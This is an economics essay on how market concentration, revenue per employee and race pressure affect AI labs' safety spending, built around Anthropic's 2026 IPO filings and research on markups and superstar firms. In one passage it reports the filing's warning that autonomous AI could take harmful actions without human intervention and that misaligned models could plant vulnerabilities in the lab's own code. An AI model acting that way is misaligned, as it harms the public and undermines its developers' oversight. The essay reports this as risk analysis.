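# Market concentration, small workforces and safety investment at AI companies

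## The question and the terms it uses

AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some earn very large revenues with few employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the preceding twelve months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). AI labs compete in a market where the leader may end up with most of the profit. Their products can do serious harm, and preventing it takes money and time. Economic theory gives equally good reasons to expect such a company to invest heavily in safety and to expect it to invest too little.

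Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees and $36 billion in yearly revenue has a new model ready for release. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the argument that might follow. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the chief financial officer foresees a shortfall in the quarter's results. The company has already promised the model to customers and reserved the computing capacity to run it. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that boards calculate in advance what a 90-day delay would cost. If the model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, the delay would postpone or eliminate about $3 billion in revenue, while some of the computing bills would continue. If the lab employs 300 safety researchers at $1 million a year each, its entire safety payroll is $300 million a year, about a tenth of the cost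 of that delay.

The figures are hypothetical, but labs do face the choice. According to Sharma, Anthropic says in the filing for its initial public offering (IPO), its first public sale of shares, that a risk assessment may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

### Amount, share and delay

Safety investment means the money, computing power or staff time that a company uses, or the delay it accepts, to make harm from its AI less likely or less severe. An observer can measure it as an amount, as a share of the company's budget, or as the length of the delays. These measures can move in different directions. A lab might spend $10 billion in one year, including $300 million on safety, and hold its main model back for eight weeks of testing. The next year it might spend $40 billion, including $800 million on safety, and hold the new model back for three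 weeks. Spending on safety would have more than doubled, but its share of the budget would have fallen from 3% to 2%, and the delay would have shrunk by more than half. The lab's chief executive and a critic could then make opposite claims about whether safety investment had risen, without either saying anything false.

Which measure matters depends on what the safety work has to do. An experiment on detecting deception in a model costs roughly the same whoever runs it, so the amount determines how many experiments a lab can run. But if danger grows with the power of the models, a safety budget that grows more slowly than the rest of the company may buy less protection each year, and the share is then more informative. Delay is the hardest of the three to see from outside because its cost is lost sales, which the accounts don't record. A delay also does little good unless somebody uses the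 time to test or repair the model.

### Safety for customers and safety for outsiders

Customers pay for some kinds of safety. A business that puts a chatbot on its website wants it to be reliable and to avoid embarrassing outputs, and will pay more for a model that behaves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what follows when several competing firms buy access to one provider's language model. One of Tsoy's examples is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, at a cost to the agency's reputation. In simplified form, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

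cost = *a* + *b* / *n*^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *n* is the amount of safety training behind the model, *b* is how much the remaining accidents cost the agency, and *β* is how quickly training reduces them. A safer model lowers the agency's costs, so the agency will pay a higher fee for access. The provider therefore earns something from safety even though, in the basic version of the model, it has no legal liability and suffers no damage to its own reputation. It may still invest too little, because bargaining over the fee leaves part of the gain with the agencies. Competition among the agencies has mixed effects: it pushes each of them to outdo the others on safety, and it also thins the profits that pay for the work.

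In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest in safety comes entirely from *b*, the cost of accidents to the firm that uses the AI. An accident that harms a third party adds to *b* only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity for the firm. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the firm and so does not enter its profits. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The user gets the image he wanted and the company gets its subscription fee, but the woman in the picture, who had no part in the transaction, suffers the psychological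 and social harm. A better filter would protect her, but it would bring the company no extra revenue and might lose it a customer.

Much of what people in the field call AI safety is of this second kind. It aims to prevent misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, such as by writing malware, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developers set. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also says that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, any damage beyond that amount falls on other people, however good the courts are.

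Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the filing lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as things that could harm Anthropic, but does not tally the harm to everyone else. This is weak evidence of neglect, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it does show which harms a company has to count when it writes for its shareholders.

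The boundary between the two kinds of safety can change. If a regulator fines companies for accidents, *b* in Tsoy's formula rises, and safety that used to protect only outsiders starts to benefit the companies financially. A company can also take on a duty to outsiders itself. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. This duty does not specify how many weeks the company should delay releasing a model.

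The useful way to sort safety work is by who would bear the harm if it went undone, not by technique alone. Training a model to refuse to help with misconduct protects the public and also protects a corporate customer from scandal. Work on loss of control can benefit the lab directly. Nolan notes Anthropic's warning that its models, which already write much of the company's code, could introduce vulnerabilities into its own systems if they were misaligned.

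### Concentration, market power and revenue per employee

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost without losing its customers. Economists often measure it by the markup, which is the price divided by the cost of supplying one more unit (the marginal cost). If a lab spends $2 on computing to answer a batch of queries and charges $5, its markup is 2.5.

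A high markup does not guarantee a profit, because marginal cost leaves out what the company spent before the first sale. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated $40 million and the cost of answering one query with it at a few cents. Developing a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. A lab can sell every answer at a high markup and still lose money if it has to train an expensive new model every few months.

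The same cost structure can produce a winner-take-most market, in which the leading firm earns far more than its closest rivals. Once a lab has trained a model, each additional customer costs little to serve. A rival with a slightly worse model has spent a similar amount on training but has fewer sales to spread it over. Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, widen the gap. In the extreme case that Bengio calls "winner takes all", one company captures a very large share of the market even though customers only slightly prefer its product.

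Concentration, market power and high revenue per employee can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as signs of the same thing. Two labs could make nearly all the sales in a market and still have little market power, if customers can switch between them quickly and each keeps cutting its price to attract them. A small software firm in a crowded market can have a lot of market power over clients who built their systems around its product. A commodity trader with a few hundred staff can have very high revenue per employee and keep almost none of it, because most of the money goes to the producers.

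AI labs, like the trader, can spend much of their revenue on things other than staff. According to figures EconoTimes took from Anthropic's filing, the company's compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026 were $8.9 billion, which was more than half its revenue of $16.3 billion and nearly three times its personnel expenses. A lab that rents more chips instead of hiring more people will raise its revenue per employee, but it won't necessarily become more profitable or harder to compete with.

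The distinction matters because market power, concentration and a small workforce could each affect safety differently. Market power affects how much money a lab can spare and how quickly it would lose customers if it delayed a release. Concentration affects how many rivals it has to watch. A small workforce affects who inside the company can object to a release.

### Two opposing expectations

A profitable lab has money for safety research, and if its customers are slow to leave, it can hold back a model without losing many of them. It also has more to lose from an accident that closes the company, which would destroy all its future profits, or what economists call its franchise value. That gives its owners a reason to be careful. As Bengio observes, a company that releases risky models may also lose its users' trust, which over the long run could give it more reason to invest in safety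 than short-term competition suggests.

The opposite expectation is based on profits that a lab does not yet have. If the first lab to arrive will take most of a huge market, a few weeks of testing could cost a lab far more than the sales it misses in those weeks. Economists study this problem with race models, in which rivals divide their resources between speed and safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious competitor.

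Winning the race would remove that pressure, but it could also remove pressure to be careful, because customers with no alternative cannot punish a careless supplier by leaving. If hospitals, banks and government offices all depended on one lab's models, the government might also feel obliged to rescue the lab after a disaster, and a company that expects a rescue has less reason to prevent the disaster. Bengio raises this worry alongside the one about too much competition, and notes that the evidence on whether such protection makes firms reckless is mixed.

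Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the lab already has the large profits or is still competing for them, and on whose safety is at stake. A lab guarding its profits has a clear motive to prevent accidents that would drive away customers or shut it down, but a much weaker one to prevent harms that nobody would trace back to it.

### The available evidence

Theory is the most plentiful kind of evidence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on models of patent races from 1979 onward and treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. Its new contribution is an estimate of how much of the pressure to race comes from impatience, how much from the danger each racer imposes on others, and how much from the contest itself. The estimate shows how strong the pressure would be if the model's assumptions held, but it does not show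 that any lab has behaved that way.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave under this kind of pressure. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, although they had expected a higher maximum to make people more careful. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when behind and less when ahead.

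The result about position is fragile. It just reached significance in one version of the full statistical model (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment has little bearing on externalities.

Banks, airlines, nuclear plants and mines have longer records than AI labs. They have all had to choose between profit and caution, and researchers have compared their conduct with their accidents or failures. How far the results apply to AI labs depends on how closely the labs resemble these businesses. The labs' own filings, policies and release decisions are the most direct evidence, but the companies choose much of what they disclose, and a record of what a lab did doesn't show what it would have done with more rivals or less money.

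Direct evidence on safety investment at AI companies is missing. In the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio wrote that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". The February 2026 edition has a narrower scope and omits that sentence, but it does not supply the missing evidence. In its discussion of market failures, Bengio and colleagues argue that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, but they cite no study that measures safety investment at AI labs. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han still described direct empirical evidence on competitive pressure and unsafe development as limited.

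A direct study would be hard even with the labs' cooperation. Researchers would need safety spending figures that measure the same thing at every company, and they would have only a handful of companies to compare. They would also have to separate the effect of a lab's market position from that of the people who run it. Founders who worry about safety may both spend more on it and attract cautious corporate customers, whose business makes the company profitable. Safety spending and profits would then rise together even if neither had caused the other.

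## Superstar firms, markups and the accounts of AI labs

A company has to fund safety work that customers will not pay for out of money it can spare. Since about 1980, the largest firms in many American industries have had more money to spare, and they often employ few people for their size. Two 2020 studies in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* document the change, one through workers' share of income and the other through markups. AI labs share some features with these firms, but the labs' accounts look quite different.

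### Concentration and the labor share

The labor share is the part of a firm's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) that goes to its workers. The labor share of the whole economy was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century, but it has fallen in many countries in recent decades. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) looks for the cause in US Economic Census records on individual firms since 1982. The records cover manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade, services, utilities and transportation, and finance.

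Records on individual firms are useful because an industry's labor share can fall even if no firm's labor share changes. Suppose an industry has two firms that produce equal value added, one with a labor share of 70% and the other with 40%, so the industry's labor share is 55%. If customers move until the 40% firm produces three-quarters of the value added, the industry's labor share drops to 47.5%, but the simple average of the two firms is still 55%. An economist can compare the simple average with the average weighted by size to tell how much of a fall comes from changes within firms and how much from shifts of business between them.

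In the census records, labor's share fell largely because business moved toward what Autor and colleagues call superstar firms, not because of a decline at the average firm. Superstar firms are highly productive and take a large share of an industry's sales with relatively little labor. Labor's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. Firms with more than 5,000 employees raised their share of US employment from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016. This understates the growth of superstar firms, whose share of sales often far exceeds their share of the workforce.

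A short formula connects the labor share to the markup:

labor share = *α* / *m*

Here *α* is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labor, and *m* is the markup. If *α* is 0.6, the firm's labor share is 50% at a markup of 1.2 and 40% at a markup of 1.5.

Markups, in turn, often rise with market share. In the Cournot model, a standard model in which firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce, the markup is

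*m* = *η* / (*η* − *ω*)

where *ω* is the firm's market share and *η* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. With *η* at 2, a firm with a tenth of the market has a markup of about 1.05, and a firm with half of it has a markup of 1.33. The link between size and markup depends on the model, however. Under another common assumption about what customers want, firms of every size have the same markup.

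Tougher competition can also produce superstar firms. If websites make prices easier to compare, customers move to the most productive firms and the industry becomes more concentrated. Autor and colleagues note that productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated, and that Europe had similar trends although its antitrust authorities were stricter with large firms. They conclude that weak antitrust enforcement is unlikely to be the main cause of rising concentration.

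How a firm became large therefore affects how cautious it can be. A firm that grew because customers switch easily can lose them just as easily if it delays a product. The study's comparisons across industries don't show which cause was at work in any particular firm, because a new technology can raise concentration and reduce the need for labor at the same time.

### Estimating markups from company accounts

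Accounts record what a company spent in total, not what one more unit would have cost, so economists have to infer the markup. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, did this for publicly traded US firms from 1955 to 2016. They assume that a firm produces its output at the lowest cost it can, and they need two numbers for an input that the firm can adjust quickly, such as materials. The input's share of revenue comes straight from the accounts. Its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input, is a statistical estimate from many firms' inputs and outputs. Then

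markup = output elasticity / share of revenue

Suppose a firm spends $70 of every $100 of revenue on variable inputs, and the output elasticity is 0.85. To produce 1% more, the firm needs about 1.18% more inputs, which cost about 82 cents. At current prices, the extra output is worth $1. The markup is the ratio of that $1 to the cost of the extra inputs, or about 1.21, which equals 0.85 divided by 0.70. If the firm later spends only $53 of every $100 on the same inputs and the elasticity has not changed, its markup rises to about 1.60.

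The invented firm's markups are close to the actual averages. According to De Loecker and colleagues, the average markup, weighted toward larger firms, rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while the median firm's markup did not change. The average rose because firms that already had high markups raised them further and because customers moved to such firms. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, attributes much of the rise to this shift in market share and to a fall in the share of revenue spent on variable inputs, with no rise in output elasticities.

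The two research teams agree on much of the evidence but interpret it differently. Autor and colleagues emphasize productive firms winning customers, while De Loecker and colleagues regard growing market power as the common cause of larger firms and lower labor shares. De Loecker and colleagues leave the origins of that power open in this study, but in related work they trace it to both new technology and changes in market structure, and estimate that the net effect on welfare is negative.

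### Objections to the markup estimates

The most common objection is that company accounts may record some variable costs as overhead. A software company, for example, may classify sales staff and customer support as overhead even though it needs more of both when it sells more. The measured variable share of revenue would then be too low and the estimated markup too high. In the example above, moving $10 of such costs from overhead into the $53 of variable inputs would reduce the markup from 1.60 to 1.35, with the elasticity unchanged.

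De Loecker and colleagues respond by calculating a profit rate that subtracts all costs from sales, including overhead and capital. Overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total cost, but the average profit rate still rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to about 8% in 2016. The firms with the highest overhead also had the highest profits. This is good evidence against the claim that higher markups merely cover higher overhead. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the increase, because profit is also hard to measure, particularly the cost of capital that has to be subtracted.

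Missing price data cause a deeper problem, because accounts usually give revenue without the quantities sold. A firm with market power has to cut its price to sell more, so 1% more output brings in less than 1% more revenue. An economist who uses revenue in place of output will therefore underestimate the elasticity. In the simplest case, the error cancels the markup completely. The invented firm with a true elasticity of 0.85 and a markup of 1.21 would appear to have an elasticity of 0.70, which equals the input's share of revenue, so the formula would give a markup of 1.

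The estimated trend in markups is more reliable than the estimated level. If output elasticities were roughly stable, as De Loecker and Eeckhout's review suggests, the increase comes from falling cost shares and shifting sales, which can be measured from company accounts without price data. A bias of constant size would distort the markup in every year but would not create a steady rise. De Loecker and colleagues also compare their figures with other researchers' estimates for single industries, which used detailed price data. Those comparisons cannot rule out a bias that grew over time in the rest of the economy.

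The formula also assumes that a firm cannot influence the price of its inputs. An employer that can hold wages below what its workers add to revenue will have a low wage bill, and an economist who uses labor as the variable input will mistake this power over wages for power over prices.

Studies of concentration have a different weakness, because they usually measure it for a whole country. Most people buy groceries near home, so if a national chain opens a store in a town that had only one grocery store, national concentration may rise even though the town's residents have more choice. Markups avoid this problem because economists can calculate them without defining a market. Local markets matter little for AI models, which companies sell over the internet, but it is still uncertain which products belong to the same market. A coding assistant for businesses and a free chatbot may run on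 the same model but face different competitors.

Economists still dispute the markup estimates. The National Bureau of Economic Research has published a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker and Eeckhout, 2017), the working-paper version of the 2020 study. The original researchers have replied, and the commenters have answered them. The claim that large firms gained the most is more useful for AI labs than the exact figure of 61%, because an economy-wide average cannot give the markup of a particular lab.

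### Anthropic's payroll and value added

Anthropic has the small workforce and large sales of a superstar firm. According to EconoTimes, its workforce grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300, and its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Figures from the investment research firm Sacra are consistent with the latest ratio. Anthropic's larger customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74%, of its revenue in the twelve months to September 30, 2026, according to Sacra. That implies total revenue of about $35.3 billion, or almost $6.7 million for each of 5,300 employees.

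Because the company is growing so fast, its revenue per employee depends heavily on the period used. Third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion. Four quarters at that rate would come to about $12.8 million per employee, nearly twice the published figure.

Personnel expenses have shrunk quickly relative to revenue. In the first half of 2026 they were $3.152 billion, or 19% of the firm's $16.286 billion in revenue. EconoTimes reports that revenue had grown fourteenfold from a year earlier and personnel expenses about sixfold, which implies that the ratio was about 46% a year earlier. This change happened inside one firm, whereas shifts between firms explain most of the fall in the national labor share.

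It also does not mean that Anthropic's labor share was 19%, because the labor share is a fraction of value added, not of revenue. If all of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those six months went to outside suppliers, $7.3 billion of revenue remained, and personnel expenses were 43% of that. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, which implies about $4.9 billion of other operating expenses. If that money also went to outside suppliers, Anthropic's value added was about $2.5 billion, less than it spent on staff.

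These limits are rough because wear on equipment that Anthropic owns is not a purchase from another firm, so any such cost would raise value added and lower the labor share. But a typical superstar firm has a low labor share because it keeps a large profit after paying its workers, and Anthropic had no operating profit in the first half of 2026. Its payroll is small relative to revenue mainly because much of that revenue goes to other companies.

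### Compute bills and losses

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contained accounts only to the end of June. An amendment on November 2 added the third-quarter results. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports them and the company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects press reports of OpenAI's results for the same period.

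| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. The two companies' margins may not be strictly comparable, since each can choose what its adjusted figure leaves out. They also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its share of some of those sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue per employee look higher.

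Anthropic's unadjusted operating result fell from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss is weak evidence about market power on its own, because it includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the donation program, without which Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also points out that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year despite its operating loss. Paying staff in shares lowers reported profit but uses no cash.

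Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A lab without enough chips to serve its customers has to pay what chip owners ask, so some of the gain from its popular models goes to them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to a single supplier, Microsoft.

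Long contracts should lower the price of compute, but they also commit a lab to large fixed payments. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. The payments extend over roughly two decades and equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Most of the cost of a small workforce is salaries and shares, which a company can reduce fairly quickly, but a lab that has promised to pay for data centers owes the money whether or not it has a new model on sale. This makes it more expensive to hold a model back.

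### Comparing labs with technology companies

The research group Epoch AI compares revenue per employee at Anthropic and OpenAI with that of public technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, Apple and Meta, and describes the labs' figures as remarkably high. Anthropic's $6.6 million per employee exceeds the $5.1 million that Epoch AI calculates from Nvidia's annual report, although the two figures cover different periods.

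The labs' headcounts in this comparison are partly estimated. The news reports staff numbers less often than revenue, so Epoch AI assumes that each lab has kept hiring at its average rate over the previous six months. OpenAI has not published the kind of registration statement that Anthropic has, so any current figure for its revenue per employee depends on this sort of projection. An error in the headcount would change that figure, but OpenAI would still be making a loss.

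Epoch AI also notes that revenue per employee depends on the kind of business, and that financial companies often earn far more per employee than labor-intensive companies. Nvidia and Anthropic both have high revenue per employee, but the ratio doesn't reflect what Anthropic spends on compute. Anthropic pays to use Nvidia's chips, directly or through cloud companies, so that spending can become revenue for Nvidia.

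The markup formula gives no clearer answer about a lab, because the result depends on how its compute is split between serving customers, which is a variable cost, and training, which is not. If half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and the elasticity is 0.85 as in the earlier example, variable costs are about 27% of revenue and the markup is about 3.1. If all the compute counts as variable, the markup is about 1.5.

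The calculation shows how much an accounting choice can change the result when one input costs more than half of revenue. Neither number is an estimate of Anthropic's true markup. Whether training is an investment or a running cost depends partly on how soon competitors make the current model obsolete.

### Pressure on prices

Market power should let a firm hold its price while its costs rise. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's costs rose and its prices fell. According to Nolan, Anthropic reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. OpenAI regained momentum in the same quarter, partly through aggressive price cuts, according to Dina's summary of a Bloomberg report.

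Falling prices can also reflect falling costs, so they don't prove that markups fell. The drop in Anthropic's adjusted margin from 19% to 15% also suggests lower markups, but Nolan attributes it largely to expensive short-term compute. There is stronger evidence that each lab's sales depend on what its rivals release. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth to a period when its models were weaker in practice relative to competitors' models, which included a well-received release from OpenAI. This is one commentator's interpretation, and seasonal demand may have contributed. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months with a less attractive model were enough to affect sales.

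Anthropic has many customers, but some are large enough to bargain. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while the five largest together provided about a quarter, according to Sacra. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This growth shows that they found more uses for the models, but not that they would stay if a rival offered a better one. A business that signed up recently may still be able to leave cheaply.

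Anthropic can nevertheless pay for a great deal of safety research. Nolan reports that at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, most of it from investors. One year of Sharma's hypothetical $300 million safety payroll would take about 0.2% of that sum. A lab in this position is short of time, because it can hire more safety researchers without losing customers but may lose customers while it waits for the research.

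### Whether one lab will take the market

A market tips when one firm's lead grows until it has nearly all the sales. An early draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives reasons to expect this for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. The first is the high fixed cost of training, which favors the lab with the most customers. When the draft was written, spending on compute for the most advanced models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years, and one version of Google's Gemini had cost an estimated $630 million.

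A single model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice. A company that has paid to train one can enter another line of business by adapting it, which costs much less than training a new one. Economists call this saving an economy of scope. It favors a few general suppliers over many specialized ones.

The market in 2023 seemed to support this. OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products both ran on OpenAI's models, received an estimated 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google received 7%. But by November 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) was describing "fierce competition". Sixteen labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, which had led the field a year earlier. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months.

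They judged the closeness of the race by a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers without a fixed test. The ranking works like chess ratings. If one model has a score *Δ* points higher than another's, its chance of winning a comparison is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*Δ*/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it a 55.3% chance of producing the answer a user preferred. Its chance against Anthropic's model, in fourth place, was 57.7%. Customers who see so little difference have good reason to choose by price.

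In the Bertrand model, two firms sell nearly identical products and compete on price. Each can win the other's customers with a small discount, so prices fall until they equal marginal cost. Under the Cournot model, the same two firms would charge substantial markups. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to the Bertrand case, since observers believed that the leading labs' prices barely covered the variable cost of running the models. Even a market with only two sellers can therefore leave them very little money for safety.

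Free models held prices down further. Meta released the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so other companies could run and modify them. In November 2024, Llama 3.1 was 73 points behind OpenAI's best model, which by the same formula means that users would have preferred the OpenAI model's answer about 60% of the time. A lab that charges much more than the cost of running such a model has to convince customers that the difference in quality is worth the extra price.

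Korinek and Vipra also thought entry was easy for anyone with enough money. Their example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which reached third place in the ranking within 17 months of its founding. Later sales figures weaken this example. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that xAI was earning less than $1 billion a year before SpaceX acquired it, as were Mistral and the Chinese labs. A newcomer could build a model of nearly the same quality and still fail to win much business.

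Revenue in 2026 was far more concentrated than one might expect from the 2024 rankings. You and Bye put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at an annual rate of $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They cite estimates for the whole generative AI industry of about $175 billion in June and close to $200 billion by August. The two labs therefore had a little over half of the market, with Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI. Market share is harder to estimate for companies such as Google that sell AI alongside many other products. The 2026 share also can't be compared directly with the 69% figure for 2023, because the methods differ.

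Sales have become concentrated in two labs, but the leader has changed. Anthropic was too small to have its own category in the 2023 figures, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue. This counts against the idea that an early lead is permanent, though it could also be expected if the market had not yet reached the stage at which a lead begins to grow by itself.

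You and Bye describe one way that could happen. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. A lab could also use its models to speed up its own research. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's plan depends on this, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The first lab to succeed could improve its AI faster than competitors with the same amount of money.

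The quarterly figures do not show such a lead growing between the two largest labs. Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But a lead built on faster research might appear inside a lab before it appeared in sales, and Anthropic said in its November amendment that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

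## Models in which a firm has something to lose

How much a lab spends on safety depends on how much money it can spare and on what an accident would cost it. A lab that expects large profits has a lot to lose, and economists have several models of when that makes a company careful. The companies in these models care only about profit.

### The basic safety choice

Suppose a lab spends *s* on safety, and a serious accident would cost the lab itself *B*. With no safety spending, the chance of an accident is *p*₀. Each extra dollar then cuts the remaining chance by the same percentage, and *k* measures how quickly. The lab chooses *s* to minimize

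*s* + *p*₀ × e^(−*ks*) × *B*

which is the safety bill plus the expected loss from an accident. It should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly a dollar. That happens when *k* × *p*₀ × *B* × e^(−*ks*) = 1, so the best choice is

*s* = ln(*k* × *p*₀ × *B*) / *k*

If this is negative, the lab does best to spend nothing.

As an invented example, let *p*₀ be 10% and *k* be 1 per $1 billion, so that each extra billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The table compares a lab that would lose $20 billion in an accident, a lab that would lose $1 trillion, and a decision-maker who counts the full $10 trillion of harm to society.

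| Loss that the decision-maker counts | Best safety spending | Remaining chance of an accident | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.69 billion | 5% | $500 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $6.9 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |

The larger lab has 50 times as much to lose but spends less than seven times as much on safety, because the first billions remove most of the risk. It also spends too little, since another $2.3 billion would cut the expected harm to society by $9 billion, but nearly all of that benefit would go to people outside the lab. A spending gap that looks modest in the accounts can therefore leave ten times as much risk.

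The effectiveness of safety work matters as much as the stake. If *k* is 0.5 instead of 1, the larger lab raises its spending to $7.8 billion to make up for the weaker methods, while the smaller lab cuts its spending to zero.

How fast spending grows with the stake depends on the assumed shape of the risk curve. In Tsoy's formula for accident costs, risk falls as a power of the amount of training, so spending is proportional to the stake raised to the power 1/(1 + *β*). If *β* is 1, a tenfold increase in the stake multiplies spending by about 3.2, whereas the increase from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in the table multiplies it by 1.5. Spending grows more slowly than the stake in both cases, but the gap between private and social spending could be much wider than in the table.

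*B* also depends on whether anyone would connect the accident with the lab. If a lab would lose $1 trillion from an accident traced to it, but expects only one accident in ten to be traced, its expected loss per accident is $100 billion, and its best safety spending falls from $4.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

### Franchise value

Much of what a company could lose in an accident is future profit. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) shows how the prospect of losing such profit can keep a bank prudent. Each year, the bank in the model chooses between a safe investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return but pays the bank more if it succeeds. If the gamble fails, the bank cannot repay its depositors and the regulator closes it. Depositors are insured, so they choose a bank by its interest rate and ignore its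 risks.

The bank stays prudent as long as

extra profit from gambling this year < chance of failure × value of future profits

The value of those future profits is the bank's franchise value. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in deposits, on which it pays 4% interest. The safe investment returns 8%, for a profit of $40 million a year. The gamble has a 90% chance of returning 12% and a 10% chance of losing 30% of the money. On average it returns only 7.8%, but the bank's expected profit from it is $72 million, because the deposit insurer bears the loss. Gambling adds $32 million to this year's expected profit. If the bank values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, its future profits from safe investment are worth $360 million, and a 10% chance of losing them costs it $36 million. This is more than the $32 million it would gain by gambling, so it chooses the safe investment.

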